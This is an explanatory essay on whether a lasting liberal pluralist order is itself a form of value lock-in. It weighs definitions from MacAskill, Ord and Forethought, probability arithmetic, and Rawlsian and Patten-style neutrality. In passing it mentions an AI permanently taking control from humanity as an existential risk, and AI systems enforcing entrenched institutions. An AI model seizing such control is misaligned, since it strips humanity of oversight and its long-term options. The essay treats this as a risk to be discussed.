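# Is open-ended liberal pluralism itself a form of value lock-in?

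## The long reflection, its liberal critics and the charge against them

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, by then safe from catastrophe, would debate what is good before taking any irreversible step. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted it as part of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks today. Liberal critics instead want liberal pluralism, a lasting order of individual rights, elections and competing ways of life in which society seeks no final answer about the good and keeps correcting its mistakes.

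Some people argue that open-ended liberal pluralism is itself a value lock-in, open to the objections that liberals make against other lock-ins. A value lock-in is a change after which the values that guide powerful actors stay within a much smaller range for a very long time. Liberal pluralism looks like the opposite, but for as long as it lasts, nobody gets to run the world as a theocracy or a caste society. This report calls their argument the lock-in charge.

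### What Ord and MacAskill proposed

In *Viatopia* (2026), from the research group Forethought, MacAskill describes the long reflection as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity, debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. Safety comes first because extinction would end the debate. Ord defines an existential risk as a "risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", a phrase that Schmidt and Barrett (2023) quote and explain in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*. Besides extinction, this would include an AI permanently taking control away from humanity. A commitment to bad values that nobody could later undo looks like a similar kind of loss, so the proposal also calls for restraint about irreversible steps.

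Space settlement is an example. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, Reason's review of MacAskill's 2022 book, says he worries that the first settlers' norms, laws and distribution of power could determine far into the future who may use other worlds. During a long reflection, humanity would hold off on claiming those worlds until it had a better idea of how they should be used.

The case for waiting assumes that present values are probably wrong somewhere. MacAskill, quoted in the charity network Giving What We Can's *Book review*, calls it "extraordinarily unlikely" that ours is the first generation to have got everything right. The case also assumes that reflection would improve our values, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned in *Will MacAskill*, an interview about the same book. If moral change is a random walk and modern societies have been lucky so far, another thousand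 years of it might only carry them back towards the average. MacAskill answered that moral change is not a random walk in general, because better arguments have some influence on what people come to believe, though he called this a weak force. The long reflection would give better arguments time to change people's minds while nobody did anything drastic. How much this would help depends on how weak their influence is compared with fashion, self-interest and chance, which is hard to know.

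In 2026 MacAskill described the long reflection as one kind of "viatopia", a society at a halfway stage that is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody in it can yet describe that future. There may be other kinds. To describe what any viatopia would need, MacAskill borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for the things that rational people want whatever else they want. Societies might have primary goods too, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds that, to steer well, a society should keep a wide variety of futures possible and have public deliberation that lets better arguments win out over time. The list is provisional, and liberals would want most of the things on it even if they didn't have viatopia as a goal.

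### The liberal alternative

The disagreement is mostly about whether a society needs a destination. The liberal side draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, whose *The Open Society and Its Enemies* appeared in 1945. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, people and institutions in his open society would share the critical spirit of natural science. Popper called this attitude critical rationalism and expected it to produce social progress as well as good science.

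Its political side is easier to define. In *From the archives*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) asked how people can set up a state so that they can get rid of bad rulers without violence, whereas political thinkers since Plato had asked who should rule. He thought the best solution known was a constitution that lets a majority vote dismiss the government. In his view, the majority need not be right, or even usually right, but voters who have lived through a government's term have felt its effects, which gives them some qualification to judge it. A party that keeps losing also has a reason to rethink its aims. A year earlier, in *Der Spiegel* (1987), Popper had distinguished only two forms of state, those in which people can remove a government without bloodshed and those in which they cannot.

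This is the origin of the idea of error correction, a society's ability to detect and reverse its mistakes. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance, as long as people can tell when things are going badly and act on it.

Several recent writers apply this thinking to the distant future. Schmidt's *The Freedom of Future People* (2023) argues for a "long-term liberalism" that treats the freedom of future people as a central goal. Schmidt and Barrett doubt that anyone can predict enough to design distant institutions in detail, and suggest making institutions "better at getting better" through experiment and learning. Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) challenges viatopia and the long reflection most directly, calling both "faint-heartedly liberal" and defending markets and democracy for the far future.

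MacAskill's 2026 essay answers Popper by placing viatopia between utopianism and Popper's "piecemeal engineering". Utopians aim at an ideal end state, and their record is bad. Piecemeal engineering means fixing the most urgent problems one by one, with no big picture. MacAskill sees a good deal in its favour but thinks it is not enough for the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain), when many huge problems would come at once. People would have to rank those problems to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and piecemeal engineering doesn't provide a ranking.

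A Popperian could reply that elections and public argument rank problems all the time, clumsily but with the chance to reconsider. That seems right for ordinary mistakes, but it is much less reassuring about irreversible ones, which are the kind Ord and MacAskill had in mind.

### Openness as something to lock in

MacAskill's own politics are closer to the liberal side than the proposal for a long reflection might suggest. *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues for a "morally exploratory world", one that keeps its options open and continues to make moral progress. It would rely on free speech, fairly free migration so that people can leave unattractive societies, and charter cities, which are autonomous communities that try out their own laws. As Reason points out, the book even allows for a good future in which people never agree on morality but compromise so that "everyone gets most of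 what they want".

*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill in effect ranks the possible outcomes. The worst would be the lock-in of narrow-minded and unreflective values. If lock-in is coming either way, he says people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". It would be better still to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, and to do so transparently, so that flawed values would not become permanent and nobody would feel pressure to win a race for control of the future.

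Removing the risk is difficult because rivals will stop racing only if they trust that none of them can seize control later, and that trust presumably needs institutions that later holders of power cannot throw out at will. MacAskill calls this difficulty the lock-in paradox, since people can prevent a lock-in of values only by locking in the ideas and institutions that prevent it. A Happier World, a video channel that made a series about the book, said that preventing lock-in means locking in values such as reason, reflection, empathy and openness to other people's viewpoints, which its presenters were "happy to live with".

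Prospect's review of the book, *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022), approves of what its reviewer calls "meta-values", the dispositions that let a society improve its morals. These second-order values concern how people may hold, contest and change their other values, rather than what a good life is. A society built on them would not commit itself entirely to one religious or sexual morality, and if lock-in still happened, it might do less damage. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, cautions that openness and flexibility "are themselves values, and often controversial ones", and that future generations may regret the open society MacAskill advocates. Stein still thinks it the most prudent way to respect the autonomy of future people.

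Schliesser argues that openness is controversial because a society with real moral disagreement contains closed-minded and morally cautious people, and has to tolerate them. Wanting the future to be exploratory differs from accepting such people as they are. A religious community that regards its scripture as settled can live in an exploratory world, perhaps very comfortably, but other people set the terms of that world.

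Schliesser (2022) opposes value lock-in, but his proposal raises the same problem. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, he calls lock-in the project of "team evil" because most of MacAskill's historical examples of it are, by MacAskill's own account, the effects of conquest. He argues that anyone who fears rigidity should think about institutions that prevent empire and promote "enduring cultural diversity". But an institution that reliably prevents empire also keeps the values of empire-builders from power for as long as it works, even if few people will miss those values.

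### The charge in four premises

Stated as an argument, the charge runs as follows.

1. A value lock-in is a lasting narrowing of the values that guide powerful actors.
2. A liberal order that lasts must keep illiberal values from power.
3. Keeping illiberal values from power for that long is such a narrowing.
4. Other lock-ins are objectionable because they fix values at a time when people may be wrong about values, and that applies to liberal values too.

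The first three premises imply that a lasting liberal pluralism is a value lock-in. The fourth is also needed to show that it is open to the same objection as other lock-ins. A liberal can therefore accept that it is a lock-in but deny that this makes it objectionable.

The first premise is about the values of the powerful, which can be narrow while everyone else's are varied. A Happier World's main example of lock-in is Confucianism, which the channel says Chinese dynasties embraced from the fall of the Qin in the third century BC until 1912. Buddhism and Daoism had many followers in those centuries. If Confucian rule was still a lock-in, then a mixture of creeds among citizens does not show that a liberal order is free of one. MacAskill's definition, as Reason quotes it, covers the persistence of a "set of value systems" as well as a single one.

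The second premise is weaker than it sounds, because it does not require a liberal order to silence anybody. Illiberal parties could publish, campaign and even govern for a term, provided that they left office when they lost. They could not use office to end the elections and rights that make the order liberal, because the liberal order would then not have lasted. Popper wrote, "No majority, however large, ought to be qualified to abandon this rule of law." He also thought that "complete openness" would defeat itself, an idea related to the paradox of tolerance, the puzzle of whether the tolerant may suppress the intolerant.

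Liberals could be wrong about their values, and MacAskill's remarks in the interview with Patel help show why. He said that liberalism and democracy are huge gains that humanity could have lost, and that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. So people's satisfaction with the values they grew up under is poor evidence that those values are right, and liberals grew up under liberal ones. None of this shows that liberalism is mistaken, but liberals can't rule that out just by feeling sure.

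One of four possible answers for liberals is to dispute the definition of lock-in. They might say that true lock-in fixes some view of the good life, while liberal pluralism fixes only second-order values. But a second-order value can still exclude a way of life, such as that of people who believe that nobody should be free to contest a sacred law.

They can deny that openness requires suppressing illiberal values. Perhaps those values would stay out of power on their own, because their advocates lose arguments or followers, or because the conditions of life keep producing variety. Schliesser mentions two old theories of the last kind. Max Weber traced the pluralism of values to the advanced division of labour, and Plato and the medieval philosopher al-Farabi seem to have traced it to the range of human passions that flourish in a democracy. If something like this is true, an order could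 stay liberal without much force. But the range of values in power would be just as narrow, so this answer helps most if coercion is what people dislike about lock-in.

Or they can accept the lock-in as harmless, which is roughly what A Happier World concludes. On this view, an order that can still find and reverse its mistakes lacks the feature that made other lock-ins bad. This answer depends on how well the means of correction work. Elections can remove a bad government or a bad law. But if the mistake were liberalism itself, people would need a way to discover it and then act on it, and Popper's rule would prevent them from acting.

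The remaining answer is to accept the lock-in, despite its drawbacks, as the least bad option. Stein reaches this kind of verdict. Popper defends democracy in a similar way, arguing from the certain evil of dictatorship while leaving the goodness of democracy open to doubt. Whether the lock-in is the least bad option depends on what the alternatives would fix in place. The long reflection would fix something too, since MacAskill wants a viatopia to be stable enough that its structures "cannot be easily overturned".

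## What counts as value lock-in

Whether liberal pluralism counts as lock-in depends on the definition, and writers on the long-term future use several. Some define lock-in by how long values last, some by whether anybody could change them, and others by how likely a change is.

An imagined case can test all of these definitions of value lock-in. Suppose the world has a durable liberal order, in which every government holds elections, respects individual rights and leaves office when it loses, and that this lasts a million years. Laws, religions and ruling parties come and go, but no theocrat or dictator ever keeps power.

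### Values that last and values that nobody can change

MacAskill's 2022 definition of value lock-in, as Reason quotes it, is an event that makes a "single value system, or set of value systems" persist "for an extremely long time". A durable liberal order fits because, even if socialists govern it in one century and libertarians in the next, both outlooks belong to one set of value systems that persists. But the definition needs a limit on how varied the set may be. Without one, nearly any society fits if the set is wide enough. Even the set of all values that people have held would qualify, since it will last as long as people do.

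The economist Robin Hanson leaves the set out of his definition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of the same book, he describes lock-in as a future time "when the values that control actions stop changing". The durable liberal order doesn't fit that description, because its voters and governments keep changing their values. Hanson distinguishes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world, or competition in a stable universe could go on until the "fittest" values were the most common. Liberals mostly worry about a takeover, but competition could also narrow values inside a liberal order, without anyone deciding that it should, if firms, churches and cities with one kind of outlook kept outgrowing the rest.

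In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines lock-in by what people are able to do, introducing the term for cases where key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". The EA Forum's *Value lock-in*, a wiki entry written for effective altruists, is stricter and requires that the values determining the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Ord presumably treats lock-in by itself as neutral, since he specifies that the futures are bad when he describes losing humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures".

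If lock-in means that change is impossible, the definition must specify who is unable to make the change. Voters in the durable liberal order could elect a party that promised to abolish elections, and soldiers could refuse to defend the constitution. Nothing physical prevents them, but they never do it in large enough numbers. If lock-in requires that they be unable to do it, the order is not locked in, however long it lasts. If the constitution forbids abolishing elections and the police enforce the ban, the change becomes very hard for voters but not for the police.

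In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman decline to use Ord's definition because it requires specifying who has which options, which is often difficult. For example, they say it's unclear whether an entity created with a preference against a certain change is able to make that change. A similar question arises about people raised to find theocracy repellent, who are free to vote for it, though hardly any of them will.

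In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill similarly objects that definitions requiring a state to be inescapable miss cases where powerful people could change their views and alter society, but won't. He regards these as some of the central cases of lock-in. If he is right, liberals would have to show that an open society has a fair chance of changing its values, not just that it always can.

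### Values that are unlikely to change

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by probability instead. Some feature of the long-term future locks in at a given time if two things are true:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after it, far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability.

Human extinction is one example of lock-in. Global value lock-in is the special case in which the values of the powerful are locked in. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a "much-reduced subset" of the earlier possibilities, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt a value from outside it. A permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. The definition also includes shorter lock-ins if they last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how valuable the future is.

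Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest treating the probabilities in this definition as those of an imagined observer, not as anybody's actual opinion. The observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random. A liberal order satisfies this part of the definition if illiberal values ever return to power in almost none of the civilisations with such an order, even if voters are free to bring them back.

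The durable liberal order also satisfies most of the other parts, though it might not meet the requirement of uncertainty beforehand. Some liberals think their values were always going to win, because the better arguments favour them or because rich societies drift towards them. If that were true, there would never have been much uncertainty to remove, and so no lock-in. MacAskill can't easily argue this, because he thinks humanity could have lost liberalism and democracy.

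The present world clearly isn't a liberal lock-in by this definition, which covers all powerful actors. One great power with an illiberal government is enough to rule out a liberal lock-in. So the charge applies to a possible future in which liberal values guide everyone who has much power, not to any single liberal country, however stable.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess about society from the settled views of a thoughtful society, which is open to changing its mind but unlikely to because it has already reflected so much. Liberals would say that theirs is the thoughtful kind, their critics would doubt it, and the definition can't settle the disagreement. Because the definition covers both cases, it is fairly easy to show that a durable liberal order is a lock-in, but calling it one isn't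 much of a criticism.

The same authors say that some stability may be crucial for liberal democracy to survive in the long run. They think it could be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. So they don't treat lock-in as bad by definition either.

MacAskill calls theirs the best definition he knows of, but in 2025 he still found "lock-in" an awkward term. Nothing marks the point at which uncertainty becomes "notable" or a reduction in it becomes "significant", so on this definition lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. He prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that

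- could easily have failed to happen if history had gone differently;
- will probably last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime;
- change how good we should expect the future to be, even in the very distant future.

One of his examples is a liberal order. The US Founding Fathers wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have since gained in power. If the United States then led the way to superintelligence, and AI systems enforced institutions based on those values, the founders would have steered the long-term future in a direction they would have preferred. This would be true even if nobody could say when, between 1787 and the start of AI enforcement, the lock-in happened.

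On this approach, whether liberal pluralism is a lock-in depends on how much it determines. A liberal order could determine a great deal even if it didn't survive. Roman law and Christianity outlived the Roman Empire, and a liberal world that lasted 500 years might similarly pass its legal ideas on to whatever came next. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) distinguishes these cases, using "lock-in" for events after which some distribution of power, values or institutions becomes "effectively permanent", and "persistent path-dependence" for events that significantly affect how those things end up.

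Some AI researchers use the word differently. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as a population becoming entrenched in confident false beliefs through feedback loops, in this case between people and the language models they talk to. In a simulation, a feedback loop made people's knowledge and values more alike, and this loss of diversity was visible before lock-in was complete. Records of real chatbot conversations partly supported the hypothesis, since conceptual diversity fell around the release of new model versions.

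By that definition, a critic of liberal pluralism would have to show that liberals' beliefs are false, but critics who call it lock-in claim only that those beliefs might be false. The early loss of diversity could still be a useful warning sign. Powerful people mostly come from the general population, so a liberal society whose citizens agree a little more in every generation probably has fewer and fewer people who might one day govern differently.

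### How much narrowing is enough

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman require a "much-reduced" range of values for lock-in, but they don't say how much reduction is enough, and that threshold is hard to pin down.

Suppose sixteen value systems are equally likely to end up guiding the powerful. We can measure this uncertainty in bits, where each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Identifying one system out of sixteen takes four such questions, so the uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

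If a liberal order excludes four of the sixteen systems, say theocracy, caste rule, military dictatorship and one-party rule, twelve remain. The uncertainty falls from 4 bits to log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits. That is a reduction of only about a tenth, which hardly seems like lock-in. A dictator who permanently fixed a single value system would leave no uncertainty.

But someone else could draw up the list differently. They might think most liberals are much alike and group the twelve liberal outlooks into four broad families. They might also think a Catholic theocracy and an Islamic one are as different as any two systems can be, and use such distinctions to divide the illiberal systems into twelve. The list again has sixteen systems, all equally likely, but the liberal order now excludes twelve of them.

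| Case | Systems still possible | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| Before any lock-in | 16 | 4 bits |
| Liberal order, four systems excluded | 12 | 3.58 bits |
| Liberal order, twelve systems excluded | 4 | 2 bits |
| Dictatorship with one fixed system | 1 | 0 bits |

The liberal order is the same in both rows and keeps the same people out of power, yet it removes a tenth of the uncertainty on one list and half on the other. Someone can therefore make liberal pluralism look more like a lock-in by describing illiberal ways of life in more detail, or less like one by doing the same for the varieties of liberalism.

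Part of the problem is assuming that every system on a list is equally likely. Under that assumption, one person gives illiberal rule a 25% chance and the other gives it 75%. If they first agreed on the chance that illiberal values would have guided the powerful without the liberal order, dividing those values into more kinds wouldn't change the total. For example, if theocracy has a 25% chance, nine kinds of theocracy together still have a 25% chance.

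People can usefully debate how much a liberal order would exclude, but the question is hard to settle. Most rulers in recorded history held values that a liberal order would exclude, which suggests that it would exclude a lot. The spread of elections over the last two centuries suggests that it would exclude less, but neither piece of evidence is a good guide to the next million years.

The dictatorship is narrower than the liberal order on both lists, so not everything depends on how people count. But this comparison assumes the dictator never has second thoughts. MacAskill points out that a global dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on their values, which would leave many futures possible. He thinks such reflection is less likely under a dictator, who never has to listen to an opposing view.

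Counting the remaining value systems also doesn't measure how different they are from one another. Twelve liberal outlooks that would all use the distant future in much the same way offer less choice than four that would use it differently. A count can't show how much the lost options were worth, either.

### Change within a range and exit from it

Defenders of liberal societies often answer the charge of value lock-in by pointing out how much those societies change. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) develops a formal framework for another purpose that helps explain why this answer is insufficient.

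The history of the universe is a path through the detailed states that the world could be in at a single moment. A persistent state is a set of these detailed states such that, once the world is in the set, the expected time until it leaves is extremely long. Despite its name, a persistent state may contain a vast number of detailed states, and the world can keep moving from one to another without leaving the set.

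Greaves and MacAskill give the existence of humanity as an example of a persistent set of states. People have gone from foraging to farming to living in cities of millions, all within that set. The opposite example they give, the non-existence of humanity, is also persistent but allows less variety.

For the durable liberal order, A would be the set of states in which everyone with much power accepts elections and individual rights. A society can change constantly, even almost beyond recognition, without leaving A. Over the centuries, people might abolish marriage, found thousands of monasteries or decide that eating animals is a crime, but the world would stay in A as long as illiberal values never came to power.

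In his 2025 essay, MacAskill mentions boom-and-bust cycles as a case where society keeps changing but is stuck in a narrow range of paths. A political version would be two parties that alternate in office for a thousand years. The elections would be real and each would change something, but the number of changes of government would not show whether the country could ever be governed in a third way.

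Whether a society has stayed inside A depends on where A's edge is. The American founders' constitution protected slavery, which today's liberals consider about as illiberal as anything can be. If A contains only the values the founders would have accepted, the United States has already left it, but if A contains everything that people have called liberal since, the country has stayed inside and A is very wide. Similar drift could continue through small steps, each of which looks liberal to the people taking it, until a society holds values that present-day liberals might want to exclude.

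Anyone who claims that liberal pluralism is a form of value lock-in should say in advance which values they think it excludes, and keep to that list. Otherwise they can revise the list whenever society changes, and no amount of change will count against their claim. Liberals are tempted to make the opposite mistake and count every reform as evidence against lock-in.

Voters could lawfully end a liberal order, rebels could overthrow it, or society could drift away from it without anyone noticing. An order that is stable against everything except voting has a lawful way out only if voters may change every rule, including the rules about voting. Whether they have that power is decisive if lock-in is defined by what people are able to do. It matters less if lock-in is defined by probability, because a way out that nobody will ever use leaves the future just as predictable as no way out at all.

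### How long it has to last

No political order, liberal or otherwise, has lasted long enough to show that it is a lock-in. Confucian rule, A Happier World's main example, lasted about 2,100 years, which may be an "extremely long time" in MacAskill's 2022 sense but is a small fraction of the millions of years that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman require.

Ordinary stability falls far short of lock-in. Suppose that a liberal order has a 0.1% chance of collapsing in any given year, which would be very safe by historical standards. It would more likely than not collapse within 700 years, and its chance of surviving for 10,000 years would be 0.999^10,000, or roughly one in 22,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

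The record of real countries can't show that any of them is that safe. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the US Constitution would have had about a 79% chance of lasting the roughly 240 years it has, so we would expect it to have survived whether the risk was 0.1% or far lower.

A commenter on Schliesser's post about MacAskill gave a local example of this doubt. The commenter lives in Wisconsin, thinks elections to its legislature are largely unconnected with what voters want, and sees no way to change that. The situation is bad and stable, but the commenter found it implausible to go from "as far as I can predict" to "forever". This fairly describes the gap between entrenchment and lock-in, since a rule can be very hard to change for a generation and still have little effect on the distant future.

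Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that governments have not lasted longer because foreigners invade them, leaders age and die, new technology favours new values, and people rebel. Democracies also change as each generation replaces the last. They argue that advanced AI could weaken or remove all of these causes, so they take lock-in seriously even though it has never happened. Hanson is more sceptical. He notes that firms, cities and nations already outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. He adds that even a power that dominated the Earth would probably have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that this might happen but would still call the billion years before it a lock-in.

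The calculation above assumes that the yearly risk is constant, but it may change. MacAskill's short 2025 post *Bootstrapping to viatopia* describes what he calls lock-in escape velocity. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then use those twenty years to secure itself for another forty. Entrenchment can also deepen, as when the world first agrees only on some minimal norms that gradually lead to more thorough ones.

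Suppose the yearly risk again starts at 0.1% but halves every century. The later centuries then add almost nothing to the total risk, and the order has about an 82% chance of never collapsing. How fast the risk falls can therefore matter far more than where it starts. A liberal society that kept getting a little better at preventing coups, invasions and constitutional crises could gradually become locked in without anyone proposing it.

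People might rebuild a liberal order after each collapse, so a collapse need not end liberal values. But if dictators hold power before the order is rebuilt, the powerful have adopted values outside the liberal range, and there is no global value lock-in during that time. Lock-in requires the liberal order to hold everywhere that matters, with hardly a break, for longer than humans have existed.

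The charge therefore applies to people who want liberal democracy to last into the far future, as Goldstein and Salib do, and who would accept the measures needed to make it far more durable than any order so far. It doesn't apply to people who hope only that it will last through the next few centuries.

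## Whether openness can be neutral

Liberals who want their order to last for millions of years could still argue that, unlike a theocracy, which fixes one creed, it lets people choose among ways of life without favouring any. Philosophers call this neutrality, but they disagree about whether it concerns the reasons for a law, its aims, how it treats people or its results.

A hypothetical faith has 10,000 members, who keep believing only as long as they never hear rival teachings. They live in one valley and have just enough children to replace themselves. Then the country adopts free speech, and outside preachers and broadcasters reach the valley. If a fifth of each new generation leaves the faith, about 1,070 members remain after ten generations and none after roughly a thousand years, even though no one has threatened or punished them for their beliefs.

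### Four kinds of neutrality

The political theorist Alan Patten defines four kinds of neutrality in *Liberal Neutrality*, and free speech in the valley meets them to different degrees.

| Neutrality of | The state violates it if | Does free speech in the valley meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | its basic reason for a policy involves a judgement about the value of some way of life | Yes, on some arguments for free speech |
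| Aim | it adopts a policy in order to make some way of life more or less successful | Yes |
| Treatment | its policies accommodate some ways of life more than others | Arguably |
| Effect | a policy makes some way of life more or less successful than it would otherwise be, and no other policy offsets this for its rivals | No |

Whether the justification is neutral depends on why the country adopted free speech. If legislators wanted people to be able to criticise the government, their reason implies nothing about the worth of the valley's faith. If they thought that a belief is worth less when nobody has tested it against its rivals, they were judging the faith. The argument from error correction falls between these two. It doesn't rank faiths, but it assumes that any belief might need correcting, which the people of the valley deny about their own.

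Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012) sets a stricter test, under which the state may coerce people only if they have sufficient reason of their own to comply. Laws that pass this test may still affect people unequally. A believer in the valley has some reason to accept free speech, since it also stops a hostile majority from silencing her. But if she is sure that hearing rival teachings will end her faith, that reason may not be sufficient.

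A neutral aim is easier to achieve, perhaps too easy. Patten imagines legislators who make the majority's religion official without knowing whether it is true, because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. Their aim and their reason both count as neutral, although making a religion official plainly favours it. The valley's government could similarly pay for the majority church's broadcasts to keep the peace, and the minority faith would shrink faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that the philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished between not taking sides and keeping ideals out of political justification. A government that paid for those broadcasts would keep ideals out of its justification but would still be taking sides.

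Patten proposed neutrality of treatment to deal with such cases. It compares what the state provides to each group, regardless of the results. Suppose a local authority opens a field to any team sport in a town where many people want softball and a handful want cricket. The softball players get their games and the cricketers are too few to form two teams, but both groups had the same permission. Free speech seems similar, because the valley's preachers may address the rest of the country just as outsiders may address the valley.

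But the valley needs quiet, and a right to speak doesn't provide it, just as permission to play any sport is of no use to a neighbour who wants the field empty. Patten accepts that this idea of neutrality requires a measure of inputs that is separate from outputs. Some cases are clear, such as a 15% tax on the goods used in one way of life and a 25% tax on those used in another, but permission to speak and protection from speech have no obvious common scale. The state could do more for the valley, for example by letting members own all the land there and turn preachers away at the boundary. Patten calls this kind of approach evenhandedness, where the state helps rival ways of life differently but to a roughly equal degree, as a council does when it builds both a skateboard park and a swimming pool.

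Free speech fails neutrality of effect whether success is measured by how many people follow a way of life or by how easily they can live it, the two measures Patten adapts from Raz's *The Morality of Freedom*. But the result depends on what free speech is compared with. If a hostile church had been censoring the valley's own teaching, free speech might have helped the faith at first.

### Why Rawls gave up neutral effects

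No policy on speech would have neutral effects in the valley. The faith declines if the state lets outsiders speak, and the outsiders win fewer converts if the state silences them. Subsidies to the faith couldn't offset its decline, because people would still remember what the outsiders had said.

Ordinary liberal laws fail the same test. Following Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), Patten notes that basic liberties make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their followers, and that a fair distribution of wealth makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals are not embarrassed by this and don't compensate those people.

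In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) wanted to show that his theory was not arbitrarily biased towards individualism. He claimed only neutrality of aim, meaning that the state would do nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine, his term for an outlook that covers most of life, such as a religion. He did not claim that the theory's effects would be neutral, because he thought that was impracticable. He also did not claim that his principles were free of moral content, since they express substantive ideas about justice and citizenship.

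Rawls accepted that just institutions discourage some ways of life. Some, such as slaveholding, conflict directly with justice, while others are permissible but fail to attract followers. He also said that a religion that can survive only by controlling the state and practising effective intolerance would cease to exist in a well-ordered liberal society. The valley's faith is less intolerant if its members want only to live apart, but it isn't much more likely to survive.

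Rawls followed the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin in holding that there is "no social world without loss". Berlin believed that values are real, but too numerous and too much in conflict for any one set of institutions to accommodate them all. If he was right, something valuable may disappear with the valley's faith. Rawls agreed that assuming only unworthy ways of life lose out in a just society is too optimistic. He thought a liberal society might have far more room than other societies but could never be without loss.

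Berlin's point is a good answer to anyone who treats a loss as proof of injustice, because every other social order would be unjust by that standard too. It is less helpful for comparing orders, because it doesn't distinguish a society in which one faith dies out from one in which a thousand do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that defenders of neutrality usually mention neutral effects only to set them aside, and cites the philosopher Steven Wall, who thinks they do so too quickly. Tahzib (2019) argues that neutrality has consequential, justificatory and intentional dimensions. On such an account, liberals could point to their aims and reasons in the valley, but the results would still count against their claim to neutrality.

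### Whether a neutral aim is enough

The best argument that a neutral aim is enough is about people rather than faiths. In Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality*, Kevin Vallier argues that neutrality between persons is what matters, because persons have central moral importance. Nobody in the valley has lost the right to worship or to persuade the young, and those who leave have their own reasons. To save the faith, the state would have to stop outsiders from speaking and children from hearing them, and both the outsiders and the children would then have a complaint.

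Rawls also set a fairly demanding condition for unjust bias. Individualistic ways of life, for example, would have to be the only ones that could endure in a liberal order, or be so dominant that religious and communal groups couldn't flourish. The conditions that led to this would also have to be unjust. But many religious and communal groups have kept their followers in democracies for generations. Patten adds that people are responsible for their own conceptions of the good, so those who have had equal treatment and a fair share of resources can't call it unfair when an unpopular conception does badly.

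These arguments make a strong case for free speech in the valley, but much of its strength comes from the rights of speakers and listeners, and little from the legislators' neutral aims. A government that floods a village to build a reservoir doesn't aim to destroy the village, but the villagers can still ask why the reservoir is worth their village, and the government can't answer by saying that it meant no harm. Once the faith has been declining for two centuries, everyone knows how free speech affects it, and those who keep the policy have to take that effect into account when they defend it. They probably can defend it, but they would have to weigh the rights against the loss, even if their aim is neutral.

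The effect is also harder to defend if it is permanent. Rawls left open whether a way of life that dies out under liberal institutions might be viable under other historical conditions. That is some comfort in a world with many kinds of society, because it might take root again elsewhere. But if a liberal order held everywhere for a million years, those other conditions would not exist.

Long time horizons cause another problem for neutral aims. A legislator can vote for free speech this year without thinking about which faiths will exist in the year 3000. But people who recommend liberal democracy because it would keep dictators and theocrats from power for millions of years are choosing institutions for their effects on which values survive, so those effects are part of their aim. They could reply that they aim only to keep illiberal rulers out, and that the decline of a quiet faith in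 a valley is a side effect. That reply seems fair to the faith's members, who don't want to rule anyone, but those who make it concede that the order isn't neutral towards people who do.

### Primary goods and communal lives

If the state can't promise equal results, it might still give everyone Rawls's primary goods, such as basic liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which are supposed to be useful whatever a person's aims are. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice in an "original position", where they don't know their own religion, social class or aims. They can still choose because they expect to want primary goods whoever they turn out to be.

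Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods are more useful for some lives than for others. Nagel, as quoted by Patten, thought the original position seemed to presuppose "a liberal, individualistic conception" of the good, on which the best one can wish for is to follow one's own path unhindered. Piper summarises the objection in *Rawls's Instrumentalism* as a claim that primary goods bias the choice against conceptions of the good that depend on relationships among people. Once the people in the original position learn who they are, they may find that they have agreed to arrangements that violate their deepest convictions. Schwartz's example was someone who discovers that she is a socialist and can't accept a society based on preferring more wealth to less.

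Suppose one person wants to climb mountains, and another wants to live in a town where everyone rests and prays on the same day. More money and freedom help the climber directly, but they help the other person only if the neighbours want the shared day too. Neighbours with more money and freedom also have more ways to spend that day elsewhere.

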